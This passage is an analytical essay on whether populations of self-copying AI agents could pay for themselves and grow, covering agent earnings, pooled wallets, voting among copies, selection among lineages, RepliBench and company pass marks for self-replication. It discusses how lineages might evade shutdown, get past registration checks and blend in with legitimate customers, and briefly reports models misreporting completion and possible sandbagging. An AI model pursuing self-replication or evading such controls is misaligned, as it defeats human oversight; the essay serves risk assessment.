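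A judge this lenient is a poor measure of ability, but it could be a useful filter. If it accepted all of GPT-5.5's good work, about 35% of the work it accepted from GPT-5.5 was good, compared with 6% of all GPT-5.5's work. At the prices in the example, filtering would reduce GPT-5.5's average loss from about $43 per job to less than $2, and Opus 4.8 would make a small profit. These estimates are optimistic, because the judge could compare each project with a professional's version, which an agent doing new work would not have. Also, withholding rejected work avoids a penalty only if the agent has not yet promised to deliver it.

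### Running a whole business

There is much less evidence about agents that find their own customers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The agent screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues, set prices, and wrote a marketing plan.

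The agent estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick found the plan plausible but stopped the experiment before the business opened, partly because he worried it might take customers' money and deliver something poor. He suspected that a few hours of human work a week could cover what the agent couldn't do. That would make the business promising for a person, but the agent would not be self-sustaining. The experiment shows that an agent can plan a business but not that it can run one, since it was a single trial with no sales and no accounting of costs.

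Agents have earned real money in a few cases. Qu and colleagues cite one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, a week of computing costs $168, so such an agent might have barely covered its costs. The figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder, and one week is weak evidence that the income would last. Most existing agents that control their own funds depend on issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, and a change in platform rules could stop them from doing so. Qu and colleagues also note that the field lacks benchmarks that measure revenue and running costs together.

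### Whether a few profitable copies could support the rest

A population can include many copies that lose money as long as the others earn enough to support them. Suppose, for example, that each copy starts a different business like Mollick's. A successful business brings in $20,000 a year, a failed one brings in nothing, and each copy costs $1 an hour, or $8,760 a year, to run. A successful copy has $11,240 left after its own costs, enough to support about 1.3 failing copies for a year.

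At the more optimistic success rate of 40%, there are 1.5 failures for every success, so the population loses money. But if it closes each failed business after three months, a success can pay for five failures, and a success rate of 20% is enough. The population's survival may therefore depend as much on how quickly it abandons bad businesses as on how often it starts good ones. (These estimates are favorable to the agents, since $1 an hour is the price of a much cheaper model than Fable 5.2.)

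How well profitable copies can support others also depends on who holds the money. Qu and colleagues describe three possible arrangements: each copy has its own wallet, all copies share one that the developer sets up, or each has its own and pays part of its surplus into a second wallet shared with the developer. They expect the shared arrangements to appear first, because developers can profit from them.

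Separate wallets leave each copy exposed to bad luck. Suppose a job costs $20 to attempt and pays $100 with a probability of 25%, with no other penalty. The average profit is $5 per job, but a copy that starts with $100 goes broke if its first five jobs fail, which happens 24% of the time. It may also go broke later. Let *r* be the probability that its money ever falls $20 below the present level. A failed job does this at once, while a success leaves the copy $80 richer, so that its money must then fall by $20 five times. Therefore

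*r* = 0.75 + 0.25*r*⁵,

which gives *r* ≈ 0.888. A copy with $100 can afford five such falls, so its chance of eventually going broke is 0.888⁵, or about 55%.

If ten copies pool their $1,000, the chance that the pool ever runs out is 0.888⁵⁰, or about 0.3%, the same as the chance that all ten would go broke with separate wallets. Pooling leaves the population's chance of survival unchanged in this example, but it keeps all ten copies working when more than half would otherwise have gone broke. This would help a young population most, because more of its copies would be earning money from the start.

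If the success rate fell below the break-even rate of 20%, the population would lose money on average, and a shared wallet would only make the money last longer. Sharing also helps less if the copies make the same mistakes and so fail at the same time. With a shared wallet, one faulty copy could spend everyone's money, and a developer could stop the whole population by emptying the wallet. Qu and colleagues suggest that authorities could also freeze or seize agents' funds, though this may be difficult with cryptocurrency that the agents control themselves.

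Whether to support a failing copy depends on why it is failing. If it has only been unlucky, its next jobs are as promising as any other copy's, and a loan would preserve its accounts and customers. If it has chosen a bad line of work, supporting it uses up money that could have paid for another copy of a profitable one. When copies have separate wallets, unprofitable copies automatically disappear and profitable ones can afford to multiply, but copies that were merely unlucky disappear too.

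### Competition and falling prices

Copies of a profitable agent may not be profitable themselves, because they would compete with it. If the market for a newsletter about park projects is worth $20,000 a year, ten copies selling it would average $2,000 each, far less than the roughly $8,800 a year each would spend on computing at $1 an hour. A thousand copies would need about $8.8 million a year just to pay for computing. To grow that large, the population would have to keep finding new kinds of work or enter markets big enough that its sales barely affected prices.

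Prices may also fall as other people's agents enter the same markets. At $2 per try, lower payments raise the break-even rate as follows.

| Payment for a successful job | Break-even rate with no further penalty | Break-even rate with a $50 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2% | 35% |
| $50 | 4% | 52% |
| $20 | 10% | 74% |
| $10 | 20% | 87% |

The penalty might shrink as well, since an account that brings in less money is a smaller loss. But a self-supporting population would also have to compete with agents that people run openly using the same models. Competition could push the price down to where the best of those agents break even. If they succeed 90% of the time and face the same costs and the $50 penalty, that price is about $8, and the population would also need 90% reliability unless it had some other advantage. It would probably be at a disadvantage, because its competitors can have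 people correct mistakes and don't have to keep replacing copies that others shut down.

Price competition in freelance work seems to be increasing. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, which followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between 2021 and early 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release and shifted toward cheaper freelancers. The hourly rate became a better predictor of who got hired, while the combined predictive power of education, work history, client ratings and similar signals fell by about 8%. A new copy without a reputation might find it slightly easier to get work, but it would have to charge less. But an 8% decline is small enough that reputation still matters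 a great deal, so losing an established account would still be a serious setback.

Prices won't necessarily fall everywhere. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets, though they also involved more hours. If agents could do this work, they might avoid the lowest-paid part of the market until others followed.

Qu and colleagues argue that an agent need not be profitable all the time or in more than one narrow field. A copy that found no profitable jobs could stop renting computing power and keep its files in cheap storage, as long as another copy or an automatic timer could restart it. Falling prices for the agents' work might then shrink the active population without eliminating it, and cheaper computing or a better open-weight model could later make the stored copies profitable again.

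## Voting and selection among copies

Besides retrying and pooling money, copies can work on the same problem and vote on the answer. This can make the group far more reliable than any one member, but only if the copies seldom make the same mistakes. A population can also improve over generations through selection, because the copies that spread best leave the most descendants. This requires copies to differ in ways that their descendants inherit. Exact copies of one model may meet neither condition.

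### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a dependable computer from components that sometimes fail. The lectures, which he published in 1956, begin with a simple method: build three copies of a machine, give them the same input, and accept the output that at least two of them produce. If each machine errs with probability η and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

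3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³.

At a 10% error rate, this is 0.030 − 0.002, or 2.8%. The table also gives the error rate after voting for larger groups, assuming that all wrong answers agree.

| Error rate of each voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |

Voters that are wrong more than half the time do worse together than alone, and adding more of them makes the result worse still.

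The component that counts the votes can also fail. If it errs 10% of the time, like the machines, the final output is wrong 12.2% of the time, which is worse than not voting. Von Neumann showed that once this component's error rate reaches one in six, repeated voting cannot stop errors from building up, and the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss. His rigorous construction, which works for any network, required an error rate below 0.73%. He called it impractical because it roughly tripled the number of components with each additional layer. He then proposed carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and repeatedly correcting the bundle.

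AI agents have an advantage in voting, because an ordinary program can count identical answers with almost no risk of error. But if three agents propose different plans and a fourth has to choose the best, the fourth agent's choice is unreliable.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models rarely succeeded with more than about six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

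The researchers had each agent make only one move. The agent received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next agent. For each move, the system sampled answers until one had at least three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, made every move correctly.

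If an answer is right with probability *p* and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

This formula again assumes that all wrong answers agree. The chance of solving the whole puzzle is the formula's result raised to the power of the number of moves.

| Error rate per answer | Lead required | Chance of a flawless solution |
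|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 (no voting) | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 2 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 8 | 97.6% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. At a 0.1% error rate, a puzzle a thousand times as long would need a lead of four votes instead of three, raising the cost of each move by about a third.

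These savings depend on dividing the work into small steps. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, cost rises exponentially with the number of moves each agent makes before a vote. At a 1% error rate, giving each agent 100 moves would about double the total cost of solving the puzzle with 95% reliability. Giving each agent 1,000 moves would multiply it by about 17,000, because an agent would almost never get all 1,000 right.

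### When voting is worth the effort

Copies that vote on one attempt could have made separate attempts instead. In the earlier example of ten steps at 90% reliability each, three agents working separately each have a 35% chance of success, for an average of 1.05 successes. If they vote on every step, they make only one attempt, which has a 75% chance of success, for an average of 0.75 successes.

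With 100 steps, three separate attempts produce one success in about 12,500 rounds, while voting on every step produces one in about 17 rounds. Under these assumptions, voting is better for tasks of 15 or more steps. This weakens the argument that long tasks require near-perfect agents, at least where agents can vote on each step.

Voting is also more useful when failures are expensive. Suppose a job with one correct answer pays $100, each try costs $2, and a failure costs another $500. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time loses an average of $22 per job. Three of these agents that vote before submitting an answer succeed 89.6% of the time and make an average of about $32 per job after paying for three tries. A population might therefore vote before sending a payment or delivering work, but let copies act separately when failures cost little.

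The puzzle differs from survival in several ways that make voting easier. The researchers knew the size of each step in advance, and each step had one right answer, so a program could compare answers exactly. They also supplied the strategy, whereas an agent trying to earn money has to decide what the steps are. Three agents may suggest three reasonable business plans, which no simple program can tally. A wrong vote in the puzzle wasted a little computing, but an agent can't take back a suspicious login. Agents can still vote on an action before taking it, but they may all lack the same information about the outside world.

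Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between carrying out a plan and having the insight to devise one, and their main experiment tested only how well agents carried out a plan. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to divide multiplication problems into smaller ones. They solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But like the task in the main experiment, multiplication has a single right answer. Installing software from known instructions is probably more like these tasks than finding customers or avoiding detection are.

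### Recognizing success

A population that can tell which attempt succeeded needs only one correct attempt, not a majority. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzes 256 answers by a small Llama model to each of 500 mathematics problems. A single answer was correct about 27% of the time. The most common answer, which would win a vote, was correct for only 45% of the problems, but at least one of the 256 answers was correct for 88%. Accuracy under voting leveled off after about 64 answers, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising.

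More votes cannot close this gap, because they only make the vote more likely to choose the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. Yet voting did better than von Neumann's worst case suggests. On more than half of the problems that voting got right, the model's individual answers were correct less than half the time. The correct answer could win without a majority because the wrong votes were spread across different answers.

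A reliable checker would have let the model solve 88% of the problems instead of 45%. Bay and Yearick note that a few fields have such checkers, including test suites for code and proof assistants for mathematics, but most do not. For a population of agents, events in the world can sometimes provide this check.

| Question | What the population can observe | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Has a new copy started? | it answers a request | seconds |
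| Can the new copy make others? | another working copy appears | hours or days |
| Has a client accepted the work? | a payment arrives | days or weeks |
| Have defenders noticed? | often nothing until they act | unknown |

A quick check, such as whether a copy answers a request, may not show whether the copy is good at making more copies, as in Palisade's later generations. Delays also limit how much a unit can learn. A unit that lasts ten days can see the results of about 240 hourly attempts to start a copy, but if a job takes a week to be paid, it can see the result of only one before choosing the next.

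The population can grow even if nobody recognizes which copies work. A copy that doesn't work makes no others, so it drops out of later generations without a vote. Recognizing successful copies matters mainly because units then know when to stop retrying and which methods to reuse.

### Mistakes that copies share

Retries and votes are both less useful when copies tend to fail together. *UpSkill* offers a rough rule for how much less: if the outcomes of *k* tries have correlation ρ, they are worth about

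*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent tries. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on training models to give more varied answers, uses this to show that reducing the dependence between tries can matter as much as making each one more accurate. At a correlation of 0.4, ten tries would be worth only about 2.2.

But the cause of the correlation matters. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of the Llama model on the same problems, its success rate on each problem barely changed, and repeated tries at one problem were close to independent. The overall correlation was still 0.40 because some problems were much harder than others, as some machines were in the worm experiment.

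The rough rule is also too pessimistic about the chance of at least one success. Suppose agents succeed on 35% of tries on average, and targets vary enough in difficulty to produce a correlation of 0.4 between tries at the same target. If this variation follows a beta distribution, a common statistical model, ten tries at a randomly chosen target produce at least one success 75% of the time. Ten independent tries at equally hard targets would do so 98.7% of the time. The ten correlated tries are therefore about as likely to produce a success as three independent ones, and even 100 correlated tries would produce at least one success only 92% of the time.

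Variation in difficulty also limits what evaluators can learn from repeated tests. Bay and Yearick calculate that 10,000 samples per problem can reveal no more about a model's average score than about two samples from different problems would, though the extra samples may still help find an answer. The same limit applies to tests of self-copying. If servers differed as much in difficulty as those mathematics problems, evaluators would learn as much about an agent's overall success rate from 94 runs against one server as from about 2.5 runs against different servers.

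Voting helps less when voters share mistakes. If three voters each err 10% of the time and half of those errors come from a blind spot they all share, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% if their errors were independent. Adding more voters cannot bring the majority's error rate below 5%.

Even rare errors can make a very long task fail if voting cannot correct them. If the model's most common answer were wrong on one move in a million, the chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle would be at most 35%, however many votes the system collected. Meyerson and colleagues found no overlap between the errors in two test runs of 10,000 moves. In the full run, however, more moves had two wrong first votes than would be expected if errors were independent, especially when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. One move needed 18 votes. Discarding long or badly formatted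 answers reduced the problem, and the researchers suggest that rewording the prompt could reduce it further.

### Whether different models help

Using several models doesn't fully solve this problem, because different models often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

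Shared errors make additional votes less useful. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the votes of five models were worth about as much as 1.6 independent votes. Bay and Yearick cite another study in which nine models judging other models' answers were worth about two independent judges. Low confidence doesn't reliably signal shared errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic could consistently give the same wrong answers, though the test covered only 46 questions.

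Adding weaker models to a vote can make the result worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was correct, so the group would have been much more accurate than its best member if it could have checked the answers.

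That 98.4% probably overstates how much a mixture of models would help agents survive, because models can guess correctly on a multiple-choice test. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to the same science questions, there were some that every model got wrong. Such questions limit how accurate any method of choosing among the models' answers can be. Estimates based on how often pairs of models failed together understated this limit by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Configuring a server is more like writing an answer than choosing one from a list, so all members of a mixed population would probably still share some blind spots.

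### Differences that selection can use

Redundancy helps a population cope with its members' mistakes. Selection can make the members themselves better, but only if some copies are better than others and pass the difference on to their descendants. If 100 identical copies each have a 30% chance of success, the ones that succeed do so by luck, and their descendants will still succeed 30% of the time.

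When agents copy a model's weights exactly, any differences between copies must come from something else, such as their instructions, stored memories, tools or supporting code. A copy could also inherit a preference for a particular model. Nolan reports that notes from earlier copies raised later copies' success rates, which suggests that inherited text can matter a great deal. But if every copy received the same notes, this would be shared learning rather than selection, which requires some copies to carry better notes than others.

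Instructions could affect how often a model refuses, as well as how skillfully it works. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time in Palisade's tests. If one line of copies inherited wording that the model never refused, that line could spread about twice as fast as the others with no improvement in ability.

A variant with a smaller advantage takes longer to spread. Suppose that in each interval most copies have a 5% chance of making another copy, a variant has a 6% chance, and both have a 2% chance of being lost. If the variant starts as 1% of a large population, it makes up half after about 476 intervals, or 79 days if each interval lasts four hours. If the variant started as a single copy, its line would still have a one in three chance of dying out.

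An evaluator would need about 8,000 attempts with each version to detect the difference reliably, far more than one unit is likely to make. Selection can act on small differences without any unit identifying the better version, because it adds up the results of many copies over a long time. However, it wastes many copies in the process.

### Eigen's error threshold

Selection also requires accurate copying, because otherwise errors destroy improvements faster than selection can spread them. The chemist Manfred Eigen calculated this limit in 1971 for early self-copying molecules. Suppose a molecule has *L* parts, and copying gets each part wrong with probability *u*. A copy is then perfect with probability (1 − *u*)ᴸ. If the best version makes σ copies for every one that its rivals make, selection can preserve it only if

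σ(1 − *u*)ᴸ > 1.

For small *u*, this means *L* must be less than about (ln σ)/*u*. A version that copies itself twice as fast as its rivals can have at most about 69 parts if each has a 1% error rate, and about 693 if the rate is 0.1%. Sinha and colleagues calculated the same numbers for the length of task an agent can finish half the time, because in both cases the chance of a sequence with no errors is one half.

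Computers can copy files almost perfectly, so a population that makes exact copies is far from this limit. The risk arises when agents rewrite themselves. Suppose an agent's identity is 50,000 characters of text, and a model rewriting it makes one damaging error per 10,000 characters on average. Only about 0.7% of copies would escape damage, and the best version would need to copy itself about 148 times as fast as its rivals to persist. If the agent copied the file exactly and rewrote only 500 characters, 95% of copies would escape damage, and the best version would need to copy itself only about 5% faster than its rivals.

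In Eigen's simplest model, any change to the best version is harmful. Many changes to an agent's instructions would make no difference, and an agent can test a change before passing it on, which molecules cannot do. Agents might therefore tolerate much more rewriting than the formula suggests, but only if their tests detect the damage that matters.

### An experiment on selection among agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested whether coding agents could improve by changing their own code and passing the changes on to their offspring. The system began with one simple agent and ran for 80 rounds, each producing one new agent. In each round, it chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few working offspring. Another model examined the parent's failures and proposed an improvement, which the parent made in a copy of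 its own code, leaving the underlying language model unchanged.

Only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest. Even so, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

| Version | Best score | New agents that could edit code |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51.3% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39% | 32.5% |
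| System keeps only the latest working agent | 23% | 32.5% |

Selection therefore produced large improvements even though nearly half of the new agents were broken. The comparison also suggests that agents became better at modifying themselves and that keeping old agents was important. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a system that always chose the highest scorer as the parent reached only 39.7%.

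This is weaker evidence about selection in a population that has to survive by itself. The researchers supplied the fitness test and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents couldn't change either. The model that proposed improvements had access to the tests an agent had failed. The archive preserved every good agent, whereas in a self-sustaining population the founder of a promising line might be shut down before it had made a single copy. The experiment also selected for coding ability, which might help an agent set up a server but not necessarily find customers or avoid detection.

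The share of broken offspring gives a rough idea of how much self-modification could raise the success rate a population needs to hold its size. If every copy rewrote itself and only 51.3% still worked, a population with 2% losses would need a success rate of 3.9% instead of 2%. If only one copy in ten was rewritten, the population would need 2.1%. A population that made mostly exact copies could therefore experiment without needing a much higher success rate, though it would find improvements more slowly.

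Later systems change how selection works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. This is closer to natural selection than judging each agent by its own score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that another system, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

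### Self-replicating personalities

The Alignment Forum essay on self-replicating personalities argues that selection could soon act on agents outside the laboratory. Because these agents keep their identity in a few small text files, adding one line is enough to create a heritable difference. They could also copy useful text from other agents, so improvements could spread between lineages.

The agents could improve by working out what to change, as well as through selection. A computer worm can improve only through selection, and only if its code varies. Deliberate changes could break far fewer copies than random ones, although the Darwin Gödel Machine's failure rate shows that a model's deliberate changes can still break an agent.

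As long as only a few providers offer models capable enough to sustain these agents, those providers could stop many lines at once, even if the lines' text files differ. Agents could switch to open-weight models as those improve, but they would then have to find hardware or a less careful provider. Providers would also have to distinguish the agents' requests from those of legitimate customers, which could be difficult if the agents tried to blend in.

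Critics also doubt that a first generation would last long enough to evolve. Websites often block automated registration, and many models ask for permission before taking important actions. Early failures would let defenders study the agents, and a line that relied on one method could die out when that method stopped working. These obstacles may keep the first lines below the growth threshold, but they could also select for lines that can get around them. If one line in a thousand had a way around a registration check, only that line would keep growing.

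Most changes could be neutral or harmful, and many evolving lines go extinct. The essay acknowledges this and treats the outcome as uncertain. The underlying model would still limit what selection could achieve, but an agent that calls a hosted model could raise that limit without evolving, by switching to a better model as soon as a provider releases one.

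## RepliBench, pass marks and why evaluators and skeptics disagree

In April 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute released RepliBench, a test of the skills an AI needs to replicate itself. The main results measure the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in ten tries, which is a lenient standard.

### What RepliBench tests

Researchers at the AI Security Institute adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backward from an event to everything that must happen to cause it. They concluded that an agent would need four abilities to replicate across the internet, and built 20 families of tasks to test those abilities. *RepliBench*, their announcement of the results, gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another.

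| Ability | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Obtaining model weights | copy a model's weights out of a protected environment |
| Replicating onto computing power | deploy a copy that can then deploy another |
| Obtaining resources | open an account with a cloud provider |
| Persistence | set up a system for controlling a network of machines |

RepliBench tested seven leading models in a sealed environment that simulated outside services where possible. The best model scored above 50% pass@10 on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of nine. Models did well on tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a server of the right size or sending cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a bank-style identity check and struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

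### What a pass in ten tries means

An agent can score 50% pass@10 while failing more than 93% of the time. If tries are independent and all tasks are equally hard, the success rate per try, *q*, follows from

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰ = 0.5,

which gives *q* = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%.

| pass@10 | Success rate per try, if all tasks are equally hard |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 14.9% |
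| 90% | 20.6% |
| 99% | 36.9% |

An agent that scores 50% pass@10 on a family of tasks must succeed on at least 6.7% of its attempts on average. It succeeds on 50% of them if it always completes half the tasks and never completes the other half. The same score can therefore reflect per-attempt success rates that differ more than sevenfold. In its announcement, the Institute says the latest models can "reliably succeed" at many core subtasks, but a pass@10 above 50% isn't enough to establish that.

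Evaluators who want early warning still have good reasons to count a task as passed if any of ten tries succeeds. An agent outside the laboratory could retry too, and a skill that a model shows only occasionally may soon become dependable. Claude Opus 4 had a low success rate in Palisade's experiments, but that rate implies about a 44% chance of at least one success in ten runs (pass@10). Nine months later, Opus 4.6 succeeded in most runs.

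Some failures are also weak evidence that a model can't do the task. The Institute saw models claim to have finished tasks without taking any action, stop early despite instructions not to, or notice that the environment was simulated and refuse to continue. Ten tries make it more likely that at least one will show what the model can do.

Ten tries may be too few. The hypothetical agent in the comparison with Code Red needed one success in 42 attempts, and an agent with that success rate would fail all ten tries 79% of the time. An evaluator would need about 125 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

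### Why passing the parts does not establish the whole

Suppose an agent scores exactly 50% pass@10 on one task from each of RepliBench's four domains, and must complete all four tasks to add a unit. If each try succeeds 6.7% of the time, the agent completes all four without a retry in about one attempt in 50,000. With up to ten tries at each stage, it succeeds in one attempt in 16. The first rate is far below the one-in-42 threshold, and the second is above it, provided the retries don't make the attempt much longer. With the same four scores, the population could therefore die out or grow.

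Separate tests also leave out some of what a complete attempt requires, such as carrying files, passwords and money from one stage to the next and avoiding detection throughout. The Institute acknowledges that success on every component would not guarantee that a model could replicate, but it argues that a model that cannot perform all the tasks probably can't replicate. A developer could cite a model's failure on these tasks as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

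That argument holds only if every part on the list is necessary, as the Institute recognizes by limiting it to "the model we are considering". An agent built on an open-weight model does not have to steal its weights, and one that seizes computing power does not have to pass a bank's identity check. Palisade's agents and the Toronto researchers' worm both spread without earning or spending any money. Failing one part of RepliBench therefore rules out some routes to a self-sustaining population, but not all.

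The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a review of the AI Security Institute's first two years of testing, gives newer results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The Institute ran each task ten times per model and appears to report the average, which would be a stricter measure than pass@10. The scores are not directly comparable with the April 2025 results because they cover only about half of the original evaluations.

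The best models were still much better at the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) than at the later ones (installing copies and keeping them running). The Institute considered them unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions. Those results date from the third quarter of 2025, before the release of the models that did best in Palisade's tests, so they probably understate what current models can do at the later stages.

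The review also gives a reason to test proprietary models with a lenient pass mark. It cites outside estimates that openly available models were four to eight months behind the leading proprietary ones. If that gap persists, anyone will be able to download a model with a given skill within a year of that skill appearing in a proprietary model, and defenders will have only that long to prepare.

Models might deliberately do badly on such tests. The Institute found that models could do this when told to. It also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose, though the monitor could have missed subtler cases.

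### Pass marks in company policies

A pass mark matters more when a company has promised to act on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set out commitments on catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths directly caused by an AI model. It called for stricter safeguards for models that reached ASL-3, the third of its safety levels. Under this first version, one way a model could reach ASL-3 was by showing early signs of self-replication ability, defined as 50% aggregate success on a list of autonomy tasks.

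A later evaluation report from Anthropic made the mark more specific. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the report as setting a warning line at 50% aggregate success on five tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

If this means passing at least half the tasks, a model needed to pass three of the five. It could do so by succeeding once at each of three tasks, which is three successes in 50 attempts, or 6%. A model with a 10% chance of success on every attempt would reach the mark about 77% of the time, while a model that always completed two tasks and never completed the other three would miss it despite succeeding in 40% of its attempts. The mark therefore measured how many kinds of tasks a model could sometimes do and was a poor guide to how often an attempt would work.

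According to the LessWrong discussion, it was also unclear whether the tasks in the 2023 policy defined the dangerous level itself or a warning line below it. The difference matters because a warning line should be easy to cross, while a line that triggers expensive safeguards needs stronger evidence that the danger is real.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the self-replication threshold with a "checkpoint", which did not automatically require stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that the company did not explain the change and made its policy more subjective, even though it should have known more about the risk than it did a year earlier.

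The version history on the page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives some reasons for the 2024 revision as a whole. Anthropic had concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. It had already replaced the original autonomy tasks, which it called placeholders, with ones it considered a stronger test. It also disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several tries, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. These reasons explain why Anthropic changed its testing, but they don't explain why self-replication should matter less.

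The policy's later thresholds for autonomy concerned AI research instead. In March 2025, Anthropic set one threshold at fully automating entry-level AI research and another at dramatically speeding up AI progress. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to show that a model had not crossed a research threshold, and said this required more subjective judgment than it would like. That month it comprehensively rewrote the policy, adding published safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps that structure.

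The website Live in the Future reports that the February rewrite removed self-replication from the capability thresholds. It also reports that OpenAI reclassified self-replication as a research topic, so a model that demonstrated the ability could still be sold.

A mark that a model can reach with a 6% success rate could reasonably be given less weight. If copies are quickly found and removed, such a model could not sustain a population, and strict safeguards would be a response to a false alarm. This supports adding a second, higher mark for self-replication rather than having no mark at all.

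Anthropic's researchers still worry about self-replication. In the October 2026 warning about household devices, they advised making systems harder to infect but also urged people to "prepare to deal with a world where they [replicators] are here to stay" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). Preparing for replicators and deciding whether to release a particular model are different tasks, and a company could reasonably use a lower pass mark for the first.

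### From 50% to 99%

The choice of pass mark can change the apparent skill gap by years. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that the test suite has relatively few tasks that the newest models cannot do.

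Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If its risk of failure per minute of human working time is constant, as Ord assumed in 2025, its horizon at success rate *p* is

16 hours × ln *p* / ln 0.5.

The table compares this with a curve on which the risk declines as a task goes on.

| Success rate required | Horizon with a constant risk | Horizon with a declining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 42 (2.4%) | 86 hours | 265 hours |
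| 10% | 53 hours | 118 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, an agent's 50% horizon is about six doublings longer than its 99% horizon. If horizons at every success rate double every four to seven months, agents will need two to three and a half years to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's data, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, which would shorten this to about 22 months.

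On the same curve, the agent already succeeds once in 42 attempts on tasks that would take a person 86 hours, so a population that needs only that success rate would not have to wait. The two marks are about eight and a half doublings apart, so evaluators who agree on the curve could still differ by roughly three to five years on when the same skill arrives. The real difference would be somewhat smaller, because longer attempts give defenders more time to remove each unit, which raises the growth threshold.

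METR's own measurements fit a constant risk of failure poorly. A constant risk implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes, about a fourteenth as long.

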